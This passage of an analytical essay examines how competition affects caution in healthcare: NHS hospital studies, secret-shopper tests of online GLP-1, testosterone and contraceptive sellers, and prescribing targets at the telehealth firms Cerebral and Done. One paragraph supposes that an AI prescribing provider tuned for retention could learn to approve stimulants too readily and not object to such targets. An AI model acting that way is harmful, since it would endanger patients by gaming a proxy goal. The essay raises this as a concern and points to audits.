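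That reversal let Propper, Burgess and Gossage test whether competition affected quality. If it did, hospitals with many neighbors should have diverged from isolated ones while the policy was on and moved back when it was off. The researchers counted each hospital's rivals within a 30-minute drive and measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. In the published version of the study, *Competition and quality*, they found that competition raised heart-attack deaths and shortened waiting times. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), which compared hospitals in 1995–98, had also linked competition to higher death rates, although the effect was small.

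We would expect both more deaths and shorter waits if hospitals were moving money from what buyers could not see to what they could. Buyers knew the price and the waiting time but had few reliable measures of how well a hospital treated its patients, so a hospital could save money on heart-attack care with little risk that buyers would notice.

One problem with this explanation is that the internal market's financial incentives may have been too weak. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) reports that researchers largely agree the market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change. Some studies found that prices fell, but one found no link between more competition and lower prices. If the incentives were that weak, it is a little surprising that they affected deaths at all. Hospitals may have responded more to pressure over waiting times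 than over price.

### Hospitals that competed at fixed prices

In the second attempt, hospitals could not compete on price, because by 2005 the government was paying them a fixed national price for each type of case. From January 2006, patients who needed planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, could choose their hospital, and the government paid the hospital they chose. The government published waiting times, infection rates and death rates on a website.

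Cooper and colleagues studied 433,325 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. They measured how many hospitals each family doctor's patients could realistically choose from, and tested whether death rates fell faster after the reform where patients had more choice. Before 2006, death rates had been falling at about the same pace in competitive and uncompetitive areas. Afterwards, a one-standard-deviation increase in competition made them fall 0.31 percentage points a year faster, when about 13.8% of patients were dying within 30 days. Cooper and colleagues estimated the benefit at roughly 300 fewer deaths a year.

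They also checked whether the result simply reflected improvement in city hospitals. Competition between local secondary schools, which is also most intense in dense areas, had no effect on heart-attack deaths, as one would expect if the result was not just due to cities. But when they replaced competition with an indicator for living in a city, the estimate was about half as large as the main one and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so some of the improvement could still be due to cities. The timing is also uncertain, because in the year-by-year analysis only the drop in 2007 was statistically significant.

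In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied the same reform with a similar before-and-after comparison. Cooper and colleagues report that an earlier version linked competition to better results on both overall hospital deaths and heart attacks. Propper had also co-written the studies that found harm from competition in the 1990s, so the opposite results are hard to attribute to the researchers' leanings.

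The main dispute is over what heart-attack deaths can show about competition between hospitals. Mordoh (2011) explains that researchers use them because heart attacks are common, hospitals can hardly hide a death, and hospitals have little chance to pick healthier patients in an emergency. But in an emergency, ambulances also take patients to the nearest hospital, so hospitals were not competing for them. Cooper and colleagues argue that competition for hip and cataract patients led to better management, which improved care throughout the hospital. They cite a study that linked better management to fewer heart-attack deaths, but their own data do not show the steps between competition and fewer deaths. Mordoh notes that researchers seem to look for hospital-wide improvement because theory predicts it.

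Bevan and Skellern of the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence from both periods and questioned whether it justified the government's plans to extend competition. Their doubt seems fair as a matter of policy. The reforms of the 2000s changed prices, patient choice and public information within a few years, while NHS spending was rising fast. The two periods differ in too many ways to credit fixed prices alone.

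American evidence strengthens the case that price plays a role. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays hospitals fixed prices. Cooper and colleagues cite research on its heart-attack patients in which competition had unclear effects in the 1980s but reduced deaths in the 1990s. A study of California instead found that competition for Medicare patients increased deaths. The study attributed this to Medicare paying too little for heart-attack care. Another study found that cuts in Medicare's rates led to more deaths, particularly where hospitals faced more competition.

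This matches the model. If a fixed price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient well, a hospital gains by attracting patients with good care. If the price is lower, the hospital loses money on each extra patient it treats well, and competition leaves it with less profit from other patients to cover the loss.

### When competition makes providers more careful

Competition can increase caution when customers want it, can see at least part of it and do not choose mainly on price. New York's garages also charged fixed fees, but drivers wanted their cars to pass, so the garages competed on leniency. Hospital patients want to survive, but in the 1990s competition did not increase caution because the buyers compared prices and waiting times and could see little else.

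Someone else can judge quality on a customer's behalf. Cooper and colleagues point out that a patient rarely has the same operation twice, but her family doctor sends many patients to the same hospitals and hears how they fared. The doctor can therefore act as an experienced customer for her. Online renewals often leave out the family doctor. A patient who goes straight to an AI provider, perhaps because she has no regular doctor, has nobody to compare it with its rivals for her.

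If both companies had to charge $5, Birch could no longer undercut Alder, but it could still keep the $1.50 it saves per customer or spend it on advertising. Alder would gain from its extra reviews only if somebody noticed the difference and sent it more customers.

The rarer a harm is, the more customers someone must observe to notice that it is more common at one company than another. Suppose serious bleeds affect one in 1,000 of Alder's customers each month and two in 1,000 of Birch's. A family doctor with 20 patients at each company would expect about one bleed every four years among Alder's patients and one every two years among Birch's, far too few to tell the companies apart. An insurer with 50,000 members at each would expect 50 bleeds a month at Alder and 100 at Birch. It could see the gap within a month if the two groups were equally healthy to begin with.

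## Shopping between sellers of prescription drugs online

Someone who wants a prescription drug can apply to ten websites in an evening, while a driver looking for a lenient garage needs one nearby. The switching rate should therefore be high among online sellers. Some of their customers mainly want approval, and others want care but cannot tell whether they are getting it.

In a typical online sale, an advertisement brings the customer to a website, where he fills in a health questionnaire. A clinician decides whether to prescribe, a pharmacy prepares and mails the drug, and the seller charges the customer's card. At Hims & Hers, a large American seller, a clinician licensed in the customer's state reviews the answers and asks more questions if needed, according to *Individual Perceptions of the Efficacy, Quality, and Safety of Sexual Health Care*.

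A seller can weaken a check at every step. The advertisement can leave out risks, and the questionnaire can leave out questions or make the qualifying answers obvious. The clinician can approve without reading the answers closely, and the customer will not know. The pharmacy may be unqualified. Drug Topics' *Online GLP-1 Prescribing Lacks Adequate Safety, Oversight* (2026), for example, describes a seller whose partner pharmacy lacked the license it needed to make sterile injections. The seller can also charge only when it approves, so it loses a sale each time it refuses.

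### Early questionnaire pharmacies and the Ryan Haight Act

Charging only on approval goes back to the early online pharmacies. Eysenbach (1999), in *Online Prescribing of Sildanefil (Viagra) on the World Wide Web*, found 22 companies offering Viagra. Nine sold it without any prescription, two required a prescription from the customer's own doctor, and eleven said that a doctor would review an online form. Eysenbach tested ten of those eleven by posing as a 69-year-old woman with heart disease and high blood pressure. Three of the ten sent the drug, although Viagra is not approved for women and her heart disease called for special caution.

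Of the seven companies that did not deliver, only one mentioned her heart, while three said they could not prescribe to women, two cited import rules and one gave no reason. Eight of the ten companies charged a consultation fee, about $75 on average, only if the doctor found Viagra appropriate. A New York garage, by contrast, earned its inspection fee whether the car passed or failed. *Online prescriptions of pharmaceuticals* describes another early test, in which all five services sent the weight-loss drug Xenical to a patient who was not heavy enough to qualify.

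In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, named after a California teenager who died in 2001 after taking a painkiller he had ordered online. A doctor had prescribed it without meeting him. The Act requires a clinician to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled substance over the internet, with exceptions for some telemedicine. Controlled substances include opioids, stimulants and testosterone. Online pharmacies that sell them must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

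The Act does not restrict most online prescribing. Viagra, birth control pills and the newer weight-loss drugs are not controlled substances, so federal law lets a clinician prescribe them from a questionnaire where state law allows it. Even for controlled drugs, the Act requires only one in-person examination. The government suspended that requirement when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, which allowed companies such as Cerebral and Done to prescribe stimulants by video.

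### Sellers that require no prescription

Many online sellers ignore prescription rules. Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers*, searched Google and Bing in mid-2023 for semaglutide, an appetite-reducing drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. Of 317 links to online pharmacies, 183 led to legal pharmacies and 134 led to 59 illegal sites. Some of the search phrases included the words "without prescription," so these figures don't measure market share.

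They then ordered from six of the illegal sites, choosing cheap ones that appeared prominently in the search results. None of the sellers asked about the buyer's health. One made buyers declare that they were researchers and that the product was not for human use, although its product page described effects on appetite.

Three of the six sellers offered Ozempic pens, and none of the pens arrived. These sellers claimed that customs was holding the packages and demanded between about $480 and $1,200 more to release them. Hungarian customs confirmed that the packages did not exist. The other three sellers delivered vials of semaglutide powder. According to the team's shorter report, *Safety and Risk Assessment of No-Prescription Online Semaglutide Purchases* (2024), the powder was 7% to 14% pure instead of the advertised 99%. The team also found that each vial held 29% to 39% more semaglutide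 than its label stated, so a buyer who measured the dose correctly would still have injected too much.

Sites like these were never cautious, so they are not evidence that competition erodes caution. But they do affect what a licensed seller achieves by refusing a customer, who may then go to a site that checks nothing. This gives the licensed seller the same "replacement excuse" as the garage owner whose rivals are all lenient. The excuse is weaker here, though, because a customer who turns to an illegal site may pay and receive no drug.

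### What licensed sellers asked an eligible patient

Licensed sellers require a prescription, but many also provide one. Ashwin Chetty, a medical student at Yale, and three colleagues tested 49 websites for a study that *JAMA* published in July 2026. The sites sold semaglutide or tirzepatide, both GLP-1 drugs. Most offered *compounded* versions, which pharmacies make themselves and federal regulators have not approved.

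Between August and December 2025, a secret shopper asked each of 49 sites for a prescription for a GLP-1 drug. He posed as a man in his late twenties with a body mass index of 35, high blood pressure and prediabetes, according to STOP Obesity Alliance's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* (2026). AJMC's *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight* (2026) reports that 45 of the sites prescribed the drug and 34 mailed it. The median wait for a prescription was a day or less, and two sites took five minutes or less.

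Only 13 sites required a video visit and three required a phone call, so patients at two-thirds of the sites did not have to speak to a clinician. When they did, the median conversation lasted nine minutes. Every site used a questionnaire, but many left out questions relevant to whether the drug was suitable.

| What the site asked about or required | Sites (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Medical conditions | 48 |
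| Medications and allergies | 46 |
| Weight-loss goals | 39 |
| Earlier attempts to lose weight without drugs | 32 |
| History of eating disorders | 27 |
| Diet and physical activity | 26 |
| Patient's own report of values such as blood pressure or glucose | 18 |
| Laboratory tests | 2 |

The question about eating disorders matters because an appetite suppressant can make them worse. *Online GLP-1s driving eating disorders, experts say*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a man recovering from anorexia who lied about his height and weight on an online form. He received a copy of Wegovy within days and lost 30% of his body weight within months. An extra question might not have stopped him, since a man who lies about his weight may also lie about his anorexia, but a photograph or a video visit might have.

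Some of the 49 sites required a photograph of the patient's whole body or of him standing on a scale. Nine of these sites prescribed after he sent a photograph of only his upper body. This is among the study's clearest evidence of leniency, because these sites broke their own rules.

The four sites that did not prescribe were more cautious. According to HealthDay (2026), two required blood tests, one had records of an existing prescription, and one withdrew its prescription because the patient's photograph did not match his stated weight.

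The main limitation of Chetty and colleagues' study is that their patient qualified for the drug. The study measures how thin the checks were, but approving him was the right decision on the facts he gave, so the 45 approvals out of 49 don't show how many unsuitable patients would have been approved.

But a man who qualifies for one prescription does not qualify for 45 at once. Most sites could not see what the others had prescribed. Three clinicians, however, each prescribed to him on two or more sites, so they could have recognized him. They either did not notice or prescribed anyway.

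ConsultantLive's *Yale Study* reports that one site first refused the patient because its data showed that he had an active prescription elsewhere, then issued the prescription after he asked for a refund. This is about the closest the study comes to showing the leniency condition, since the seller changed its decision after learning that it was about to lose the sale. But this is a single case, and the clinician may have reconsidered for another reason, such as learning that the patient had never received the other drug.

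Payment also depended on approval. Of the 45 sites that prescribed, 34 charged the patient and shipped the drug without asking him to confirm the order. A customer who had second thoughts or had applied to several sellers to compare them could end up with drugs he no longer wanted.

### Patients whom sellers should have refused

Justin Dubin, a urologist, posed as an unsuitable patient for a study of online testosterone sellers that he and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022. He presented himself as a 34-year-old with low energy and low libido who wanted to have children, though testosterone treatment can suppress sperm production. His testosterone level was 675, and the urologists' guideline recommends treatment only below 300, he told Denver7's *What are the risks of testosterone replacement therapy*.

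Six of the seven companies offered him testosterone, according to HealthDay's *Direct-to-Consumer Testosterone Not Offered in Accordance With Guidelines* (2022). Only one of the seven asked about recent heart problems or plans to have children. Five of the six that offered treatment did not mention that it can thicken the blood by raising the red blood cell count.

*Direct-to-Consumer Online Platforms Expand Access, but Often Fail to Convey Risks*, in Endocrine News, reports that Dubin completed laboratory tests and a consultation for each of these sellers. But six of the seven had no testosterone level above which they would refuse treatment, so the blood test could not rule anyone out. A customer would have seen a more thorough process than on most of Chetty and colleagues' sites, but with less caution behind it.

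Dubin's sample of seven companies was small. A later review of 253 testosterone websites worldwide, *Discordance Between Online Information and Male Hypogonadism Clinical Guidelines*, found that only about 10% stated that they prescribed to men with normal levels. Dubin's companies may have been unusually lenient, or companies may be more lenient than they admit on their websites. Only more test purchases could show which is true.

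Online birth control sellers did far better. In *A Study of Telecontraception*, Jain, Schwarz and Mehrotra (2019) sent seven trained patients to nine sellers, for 63 visits in all. In 45 visits the patient had a condition that made some or all birth control pills unsafe for her, and sellers prescribed an unsafe pill in only three of these. The average visit took 7.5 minutes, and three of the nine sellers required no contact with a clinician, so a short questionnaire can evidently still screen patients carefully. Jain and colleagues suggest that these sellers may follow guidelines more closely than ordinary clinics do.

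This may be partly because refusing cost these sellers little. In 36 of the 45 visits, only pills containing estrogen were unsafe for the patient, so a seller could offer her one without estrogen. Only one of those visits ended in a wrong prescription. In the other nine, the patient had a liver tumor that made every kind of pill inadvisable, so a careful seller had no pill to sell her. Two of those visits ended in a prescription.

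With so few errors, a split this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in ten. The tumor is also rare, and some questionnaires may not have covered it. Still, the pattern matches the leniency condition's prediction, and a larger study could cheaply check whether it holds.

### How much of this is due to competition

None of these studies compared sellers with many rivals to sellers with few, or followed the same sellers as rivals arrived. They show that sellers in markets with many competitors often do little checking, but a seller with no competitors might also do little.

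The practice of charging only on approval makes this a serious possibility, because a refusal then costs the seller the sale itself as well as any future business. If f is the profit on that sale, the leniency condition becomes

f + s × V > d × F.

If f is $75 and the expected penalty, d × F, is $50, leniency is profitable even when s is zero, meaning that the customer has nowhere else to go. Competition can strengthen the seller's incentive to be lenient by raising s.

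There are also fewer independent rivals than websites. AJMC cites reporting that many telehealth brands share the medical groups that employ their clinicians. A customer refused by one brand may therefore get the same clinician at another, in which case the clinician loses nothing by refusing him the first time.

Drug shortages, brand prices and weak enforcement could also explain the sellers' limited checks. GLP-1s were in short supply between 2022 and 2025, and pharmacies were allowed to make copies, which helped create the industry that Chetty and colleagues tested. But the semaglutide shortage had ended by February 2025, according to *Investigating GLP-1 sourcing preferences on social media and motivations for use*. Chetty and colleagues began their test six months later. The shortage therefore better explains why so many of these sellers exist than why they asked so little after it ended.

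High prices send customers online. Connecticut Public's *Yale researchers show lack of oversight, ease in obtaining GLP-1 drugs online* (2026) reports that some brand-name GLP-1s cost more than $1,200 a month without insurance or discounts, while the median price in the Yale study was $217. In PhillyVoice's *When buying GLP-1 weight-loss drugs online, it's easy to bypass doctor consultations* (2026), Reshma Ramachandran, the study's senior author, blamed brand-name prices and poor insurance coverage for "gray markets" that force patients into trade-offs. Patients who pay for themselves have no insurer to question the prescription or notice that one seller's customers fare worse than another's.

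Brand prices cannot explain the testosterone result. KFF Health News found that online sellers charged an average of $129 a month for testosterone, more than 50 times what Medicare pays per milligram. It also described these sites as a way around doctors who refuse to prescribe it. *Direct-to-Consumer Erectile Dysfunction Medications* reports that erectile dysfunction drugs also often cost more online than at a local pharmacy. These customers were clearly choosing sellers for reasons other than price. Some were paying for privacy or convenience, and some probably to get a prescription approved.

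Weak enforcement is harder to rule out, because it affects all of these drugs. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced warning letters to 30 telehealth companies that sold compounded GLP-1s. It objected mainly to claims that the products were the same as approved drugs and to branding that hid who made them. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that the agency sent 25 more letters in June, again over marketing claims.

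A seller could satisfy the FDA by rewriting its website without changing its questionnaire. State medical boards are mainly responsible for judging whether a clinician asked enough questions, and they rarely see a prescription unless somebody complains. So d is probably close to zero for cursory checking.

### What patients gain from easy access

A quick approval was a good outcome for the patient Chetty and colleagues invented. He was obese, had early signs of diabetes and qualified for treatment that many insurers do not cover. Nearly one in five adults who take a GLP-1 get their prescription online, according to Pharmacy Times' *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight, Secret Shopper Study Finds* (2026). Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*, reports that supporters of compounding say it lowers prices and helps patients who need an individualized version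 of a drug.

The treatment also seems to work when patients get it online. *After the Prescription* cites a study in which more than 50,000 telehealth patients on GLP-1s lost an average of 19% of their weight after 12 months, about as much as in major clinical trials. That average may overstate the benefit if it leaves out people who quit because the drug failed or made them ill. Dubin told KFF Health News that telemedicine helps men who are too embarrassed to discuss erectile dysfunction.

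The evidence of harm is incomplete as well. By late May 2026, the FDA had received more than 1,700 reports of adverse events linked to compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide. Many harms go unreported, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the harm. Without knowing how many people took these drugs, we cannot calculate a rate of reported events to compare with the rate for brand-name versions. Chetty and colleagues did not track patients after a sale.

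A fair judgment also needs a comparison with ordinary doctors, but none of these secret-shopper studies sent the same patients to a clinic. If a busy family doctor asks about eating disorders less than half the time, the 27 sites that asked are doing better than the care they replace.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The most direct test would build on the refund request. Two testers with the same disqualifying condition would apply to each seller. When a seller refused them, one would accept the decision and the other would say he was going to a rival. If sellers reversed more refusals for the second tester, the likely reason would be the threat of losing him, because brand prices, enforcement and the patient's health would be the same for both.

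Such a test would measure the effect of one customer threatening to leave, but not the effect of having more rivals. To measure that, researchers could send the same set of patients to sellers in states with few competitors and in states with many. A rule change could help isolate the effect of enforcement. In 2025, for instance, Britain's pharmacy regulator told online pharmacies to verify a customer's weight independently before supplying weight-loss drugs, so researchers could compare approvals of ineligible patients before and after.

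Including cheap generic drugs would help to separate out the effect of brand prices, and including ordinary clinics would provide the missing benchmark. Even so, with about 50 sellers, some of which would never refuse anyone, the refund test could detect only a large difference between the two testers.

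## How telehealth firms turned customer retention into prescribing targets

Secret shoppers can see what a seller decides, but they rarely learn why. Federal investigations of two American telehealth firms, Cerebral and Done, have revealed some of the targets, pay rules and software behind such decisions. Both firms sold monthly subscriptions, and their clinicians prescribed stimulants such as Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

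A subscription can make refusing to prescribe more expensive for a telehealth firm. Suppose a patient pays $100 a month and has a 10% chance of leaving each month. On average, she stays ten months and pays $1,000. If a prescription lowers her chance of leaving to 8%, those averages rise to 12.5 months and $1,250. Not prescribing then costs the firm an average of $250 in revenue, even if she doesn't cancel that day.

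The firm, not the clinician, loses that $250. Cerebral generally paid its clinicians $35 to $45 a visit, and a reckless prescription could put their licenses at risk. The firm therefore had a reason to want more prescriptions, but its clinicians could refuse to write them and had little to gain by agreeing.

### A target for first visits at Cerebral

Cerebral admitted in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) that its managers had tried to raise the share of patients who got prescriptions. In return, the department did not prosecute the company. In May 2021 the chief executive learned that the share of patients on medication plans who got a prescription after their first 30-minute visit had fallen from about 95% in January to 91% in March. He believed that patients who received drugs stayed longer, so he told staff to bring the rate back to 95% and called this the company's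 "HIGHEST PRIORITY."

These patients had chosen a plan that included medication, so a high prescribing rate was not suspicious in itself, and the rate was already 95% that January. But it covered every first visit, whatever the diagnosis, so it did not show whether a refusal to prescribe was justified. Cerebral's chief medical officer told colleagues that there were good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit, such as that the patient might want time to think or might be seeking drugs to misuse. Some managers also knew that no medical research supported a 95% target.

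In July 2021 managers at Cerebral called 45 clinicians to discuss their prescribing rates, with notes that put the "optimal" rate at 90–95%. From January 2022 the company offered bonuses to supervisors whose clinicians prescribed more often. Supervisors also had to speak to any clinician who left more than 20% of patients without a prescription after the first visit, and could issue a disciplinary "flag" if the clinician had no valid medical reason.

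The prescribing rate had fallen to about 83% by December 2021, and the pressure did not raise it afterwards. To return to 95%, clinicians would have had to prescribe to about seven in ten of the patients who were leaving without a drug. Some clinicians asked whether the target amounted to "pill pushing," and managers backed away from enforcing it. Only two supervisors received bonuses, of $1,500 each, and Cerebral later reissued those on other grounds.

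The patients may also have changed. Cerebral began treating ADHD in February 2021 and then expanded the service state by state, which may have brought in more people whom a careful clinician would refuse. The first-visit target is therefore good evidence of what managers wanted, but it is not good evidence that clinicians became more lenient.

### The target for stimulants

A second target seems to have had more effect. In October 2021, managers at Cerebral found that retention was about 5–8% higher among ADHD patients who received a controlled substance than among those who received another ADHD drug. The company had in effect estimated how much more likely a patient was to stay if she got the controlled substance, which is part of its own leniency condition.

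The chief executive called the difference "very significant." He also argued that stimulants are the usual first treatment for ADHD and that patients keep taking them, which is a fair medical point. But patients stay with a service whether it gives them an effective drug or a drug to misuse, so retention figures don't distinguish treatment from misuse.

At the time, 52.7% of Cerebral's 2,128 patients with ADHD and no accompanying condition had received a stimulant. Managers planned to raise this share to 70% within two months and eventually to "near 100%." In emails about patients who had not received a stimulant, they asked clinicians to consider either switching the drug or amending the diagnosis to justify the treatment. Between December 2021 and February 2022, managers contacted more than 500 clinicians about over 1,700 patient charts.

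Managers credited the emails with all 240 extra prescriptions they counted among 800 patients flagged in one month. This overstates the effect, because they had no comparison group and some clinicians would have changed the treatment anyway, but the emails probably did change some decisions. Clinicians may find it easier to go along with a target when it comes with a treatment guideline than when it is only a demand for more prescriptions.

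If the ADHD diagnoses were correct, many of these patients may have benefited from the stimulants. But some clinicians had told managers that they doubted many of the diagnoses, which rested entirely on patients' own accounts. Once a clinician has recorded a doubtful diagnosis, a guideline that recommends stimulants makes prescribing them look responsible, so much of the necessary caution has to come at the diagnosis.

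The pay rules also favored prescribing controlled drugs. Clinicians had to check a state database for a patient's other controlled prescriptions. Cerebral paid them $10 for the check when they prescribed or refilled a stimulant for ADHD, but nothing when the patient had a different condition. Nurses who covered for absent clinicians earned $25 for each controlled prescription and $10 for any other.

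Until 2022, Cerebral patients could ask for another clinician if one refused to prescribe a drug. A second opinion can correct a wrong refusal, but it also lets a patient shop for approval without leaving the company. If each clinician independently has a 10% chance of approving an unsuitable patient, seeing five of them gives that patient a 41% chance of getting the drug. The firm can then keep the subscriber even if four of the five clinicians refused.

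Cerebral dismissed its chief executive in May 2022 and dropped the first-visit target. That October, it stopped prescribing controlled substances. Under an agreement two years later, it forfeited $3.652 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*. Prosecutors deferred a further fine of $2.922 million because the company could not pay it.

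The forfeited sum was the prosecutors' estimate of what Cerebral had earned from the extra ADHD prescriptions. A penalty that only takes back the gain will not deter a firm that cares only about profit and thinks it might escape detection. The fine would bring the total to 1.8 times the gain, enough to deter such a firm only if it thought the chance of detection was above 56%. Losing its whole stimulant business may well have hurt Cerebral more than the payment did.

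### Pay and refill software at Done

Done's methods were cruder. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and defraud insurers. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) reports that He received six years in prison and Brody two, for a scheme that distributed over 37 million Adderall pills. Earlier government announcements gave larger totals, such as the figure of over 40 million in the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted* (2025).

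The telehealth firm Done capped first visits at half the length of a typical examination. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not take part, so it could select lenient prescribers instead of persuading reluctant ones. Aiken and Newsome (2026) explain in *ADHD Undone* that Done paid clinicians by the refill rather than by the visit. Some earned up to $60,000 a month by signing an Adderall prescription every 30 seconds, while the company paid nothing for follow-up care.

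After the first diagnosis, Done's software generated a monthly message saying that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician signed the prescription. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and clinicians authorized refills for patients who had died.

Brody prescribed stimulants to 6,559 patients he had never evaluated and whose records he had never read. He said each refill took him 30 seconds, so one prescription per patient would have taken about 55 hours. A 15-minute visit with each patient, the length of a short follow-up at Cerebral, would have taken about 1,640 hours.

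Done also offered second opinions to patients who complained that a clinician had denied them Adderall, and it barred clinicians from discharging patients. Three mothers testified that they had warned the company to stop prescribing to their children and that it ignored them.

An AI provider could reach the same result in fewer steps. Its developer could train or tune it to approve more requests, keep more subscribers or spend less time on each case. Any of these targets could reward leniency unless someone separately measured wrong approvals. This could happen even if the developer didn't intend it, because a system tuned for retention could learn to prescribe stimulants more readily if patients who get them stay longer. Cerebral's clinicians could object to their target, and its managers backed down, but an AI system might not object. One advantage of software is that an auditor could run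 the old and new versions on the same cases and see exactly which decisions had changed.

### Pharmacies that refused to fill the prescriptions

The firms still needed pharmacies to dispense the drugs. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* (2026), a pharmacist shares responsibility for ensuring that a prescription for a controlled substance has a legitimate medical purpose. Anyone who knowingly fills a prescription that lacks one faces penalties.

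In May 2022, Walmart and CVS announced that they would stop filling prescriptions for controlled substances from Cerebral and Done. *Walmart, CVS to halt filling prescriptions for controlled substances by Cerebral, Done* (Rajesh, Babu and Cavale, 2022) reports that both chains had reviewed the firms first, and that CVS could not resolve its concerns.

The large pharmacy chains lost a sale each time they refused to fill a prescription, but these firms' subscribers were a small part of their business, and the legal risk could be serious. A chain can also compare prescriptions from many of a firm's clinicians, which may reveal a pattern that no single prescription would.

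But this check came only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that federal prosecutors had subpoenaed Cerebral, and after Cerebral had decided to phase out most controlled prescriptions. The block was also blunt. KFF Health News' *CVS Says It Will No Longer Fill Certain Prescriptions* (2022) notes that it would affect thousands of patients, some of whom presumably needed their medicine.

Internal documents showed that He created a second company, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get past pharmacies' blocks on Done. Prosecutors have since charged both companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*, though an indictment is only an allegation. A pharmacy that blocks a firm by name can lose track of it when the name changes. Reviews of each prescription would be harder to evade but would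 take pharmacists much more time.

### Stimulant prescribing across the market

Cerebral and Done are known because investigators caught them, so their records show how a firm can turn retention into pressure on clinicians, but not how common this is. Semuels (2026), in *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'*, reports that sites with little medical oversight are flourishing. The article describes one case, also chosen because something went wrong, in which an elderly man's blood pressure kept dropping until his primary care provider discovered that he was taking an erectile dysfunction drug from a telehealth site.

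*Stimulant, Antidepressant, and Opioid Telehealth Prescription Trends Between 2019 and 2022* (Nagappan, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims for 55.3 million people and found that stimulant prescriptions rose by 37.5% from 2019 to 2022. The share from telehealth visits grew from 1.4% to 38.1%.

The study's figures for other drugs make telehealth a less convincing explanation for the increase. Antidepressant prescriptions rose by 20.9% as telehealth's share of them grew from 1.5% to 31.4%, although people have much less reason to shop around for antidepressants. Opioid prescriptions fell by 17.2% even though telehealth's share grew from almost nothing to 8.4%. The data also exclude direct-to-consumer companies and prescriptions that patients paid for themselves, so the recorded growth was mostly in ordinary insured care.

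Stimulant use was already rising before the pandemic. *Trends in Stimulant Prescription Fills Among Commercially Insured Children and Adults* (Danielson, Bohm and colleagues, 2023) found an increase between 2016 and 2021, with the largest yearly jumps in 2020–2021. *Population-level trends in ADHD medication prescribing* (JAMA Network Open, 2025) summarizes a later study, led by a researcher in Ottawa, which also found that prescribing accelerated in 2020. The causes probably extended well beyond a few start-ups.

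Telehealth did not generally mean less follow-up. At the height of the pandemic, most first stimulant prescriptions came by telemedicine, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than Half of New Stimulant Prescriptions at Pandemic's Height* (2024). Psychiatric News' *Adult Stimulant Initiations Via Telemedicine Found to Rise at Height of Pandemic* reports that only 21.8% of adults who started a stimulant between 2019 and 2022 saw the prescriber again within 30 days, but those who started by telemedicine were about 60% more likely to do so. This suggests that Done's patients lacked follow-up because of how the company paid its clinicians, not because the visits were online.

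Studies of addiction are also fairly reassuring. The University of Michigan's *Does getting ADHD drugs via telehealth increase addiction risk?* describes a study of 77,153 people who started stimulants in 2021. Within a year, 3.7% of those who started by telehealth were newly diagnosed with a substance use disorder, compared with 3.2% of those who started in person. After the researchers adjusted for other psychiatric conditions, the gap disappeared except among people aged 26 to 34.

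Mass General Brigham's *Prescribing ADHD Medications via Telehealth* reports on a smaller study of 7,944 patients in one hospital system. Patients who saw their doctor only online had no higher overall risk, but those who received their first prescription by telehealth had a sixfold higher risk of stimulant addiction. Only 19 patients in the study developed that addiction, according to HealthDay's *ADHD Stimulants Can Be Safely Prescribed Via Telehealth, Study Argues*, so the result could be chance.

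These studies are better evidence about telehealth than about subscription firms. Hospital doctors do not have to keep subscribers, and a patient who paid Done directly for a visit might not appear in insurance records as a telehealth patient. None of the studies compared markets with different levels of competition.

### Antibiotics and competition in Taiwan

A study of ordinary doctors in Taiwan did make that comparison. Taiwan's public insurance pays private clinics and hospitals fixed fees, and patients pay less than $5 a visit, so providers cannot easily compete on price. Many patients with colds expect an antibiotic, although most colds are viral and antibiotics do not help. Like customers at New York's garages, these patients could tell whether they had got what they came for.

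Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale (2015), in *Health Care Competition and Antibiotic Use in Taiwan*, followed 200,000 patients through about 21.5 million visits between 1997 and 2005. They measured competition in each township by summing the squares of the providers' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 when many small providers share the market. A fairly competitive township (the 25th percentile) had about two more hospitals and 49 more clinics than a fairly concentrated one (the 75th), and its antibiotic prescribing was 1.2 percentage points higher, an increase of 6.6%.

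To test whether patients in crowded townships were simply sicker or more insistent, Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale compared visits by the same patient to different townships within the same three months. The relationship barely changed in this comparison, but it shrank by more than 80% when they compared visits with the same diagnosis.

Most of the effect may have come from differences in illness. But as Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale point out, doctors may also choose a diagnosis that justifies the antibiotic, in which case comparing patients with the same diagnosis hides some of the doctors' leniency. This is a realistic concern, since Cerebral's emails invited clinicians to amend a diagnosis to fit the treatment. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

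The study also found that 39% of patients overall saw the same doctor at their next visit, and that those who received an antibiotic were 4.3 percentage points more likely to do so. For doctors who treated many respiratory infections, the difference was 14 points.

In 2001 Taiwan began requiring more evidence of a bacterial infection before doctors prescribed antibiotics for colds and sore throats, and it audited those who prescribed often. Antibiotic use fell by 16% in 2002, and the link between competition and prescribing weakened by almost half. The leniency condition predicts this when detection becomes more likely. But the rule applied everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected group of doctors for comparison.

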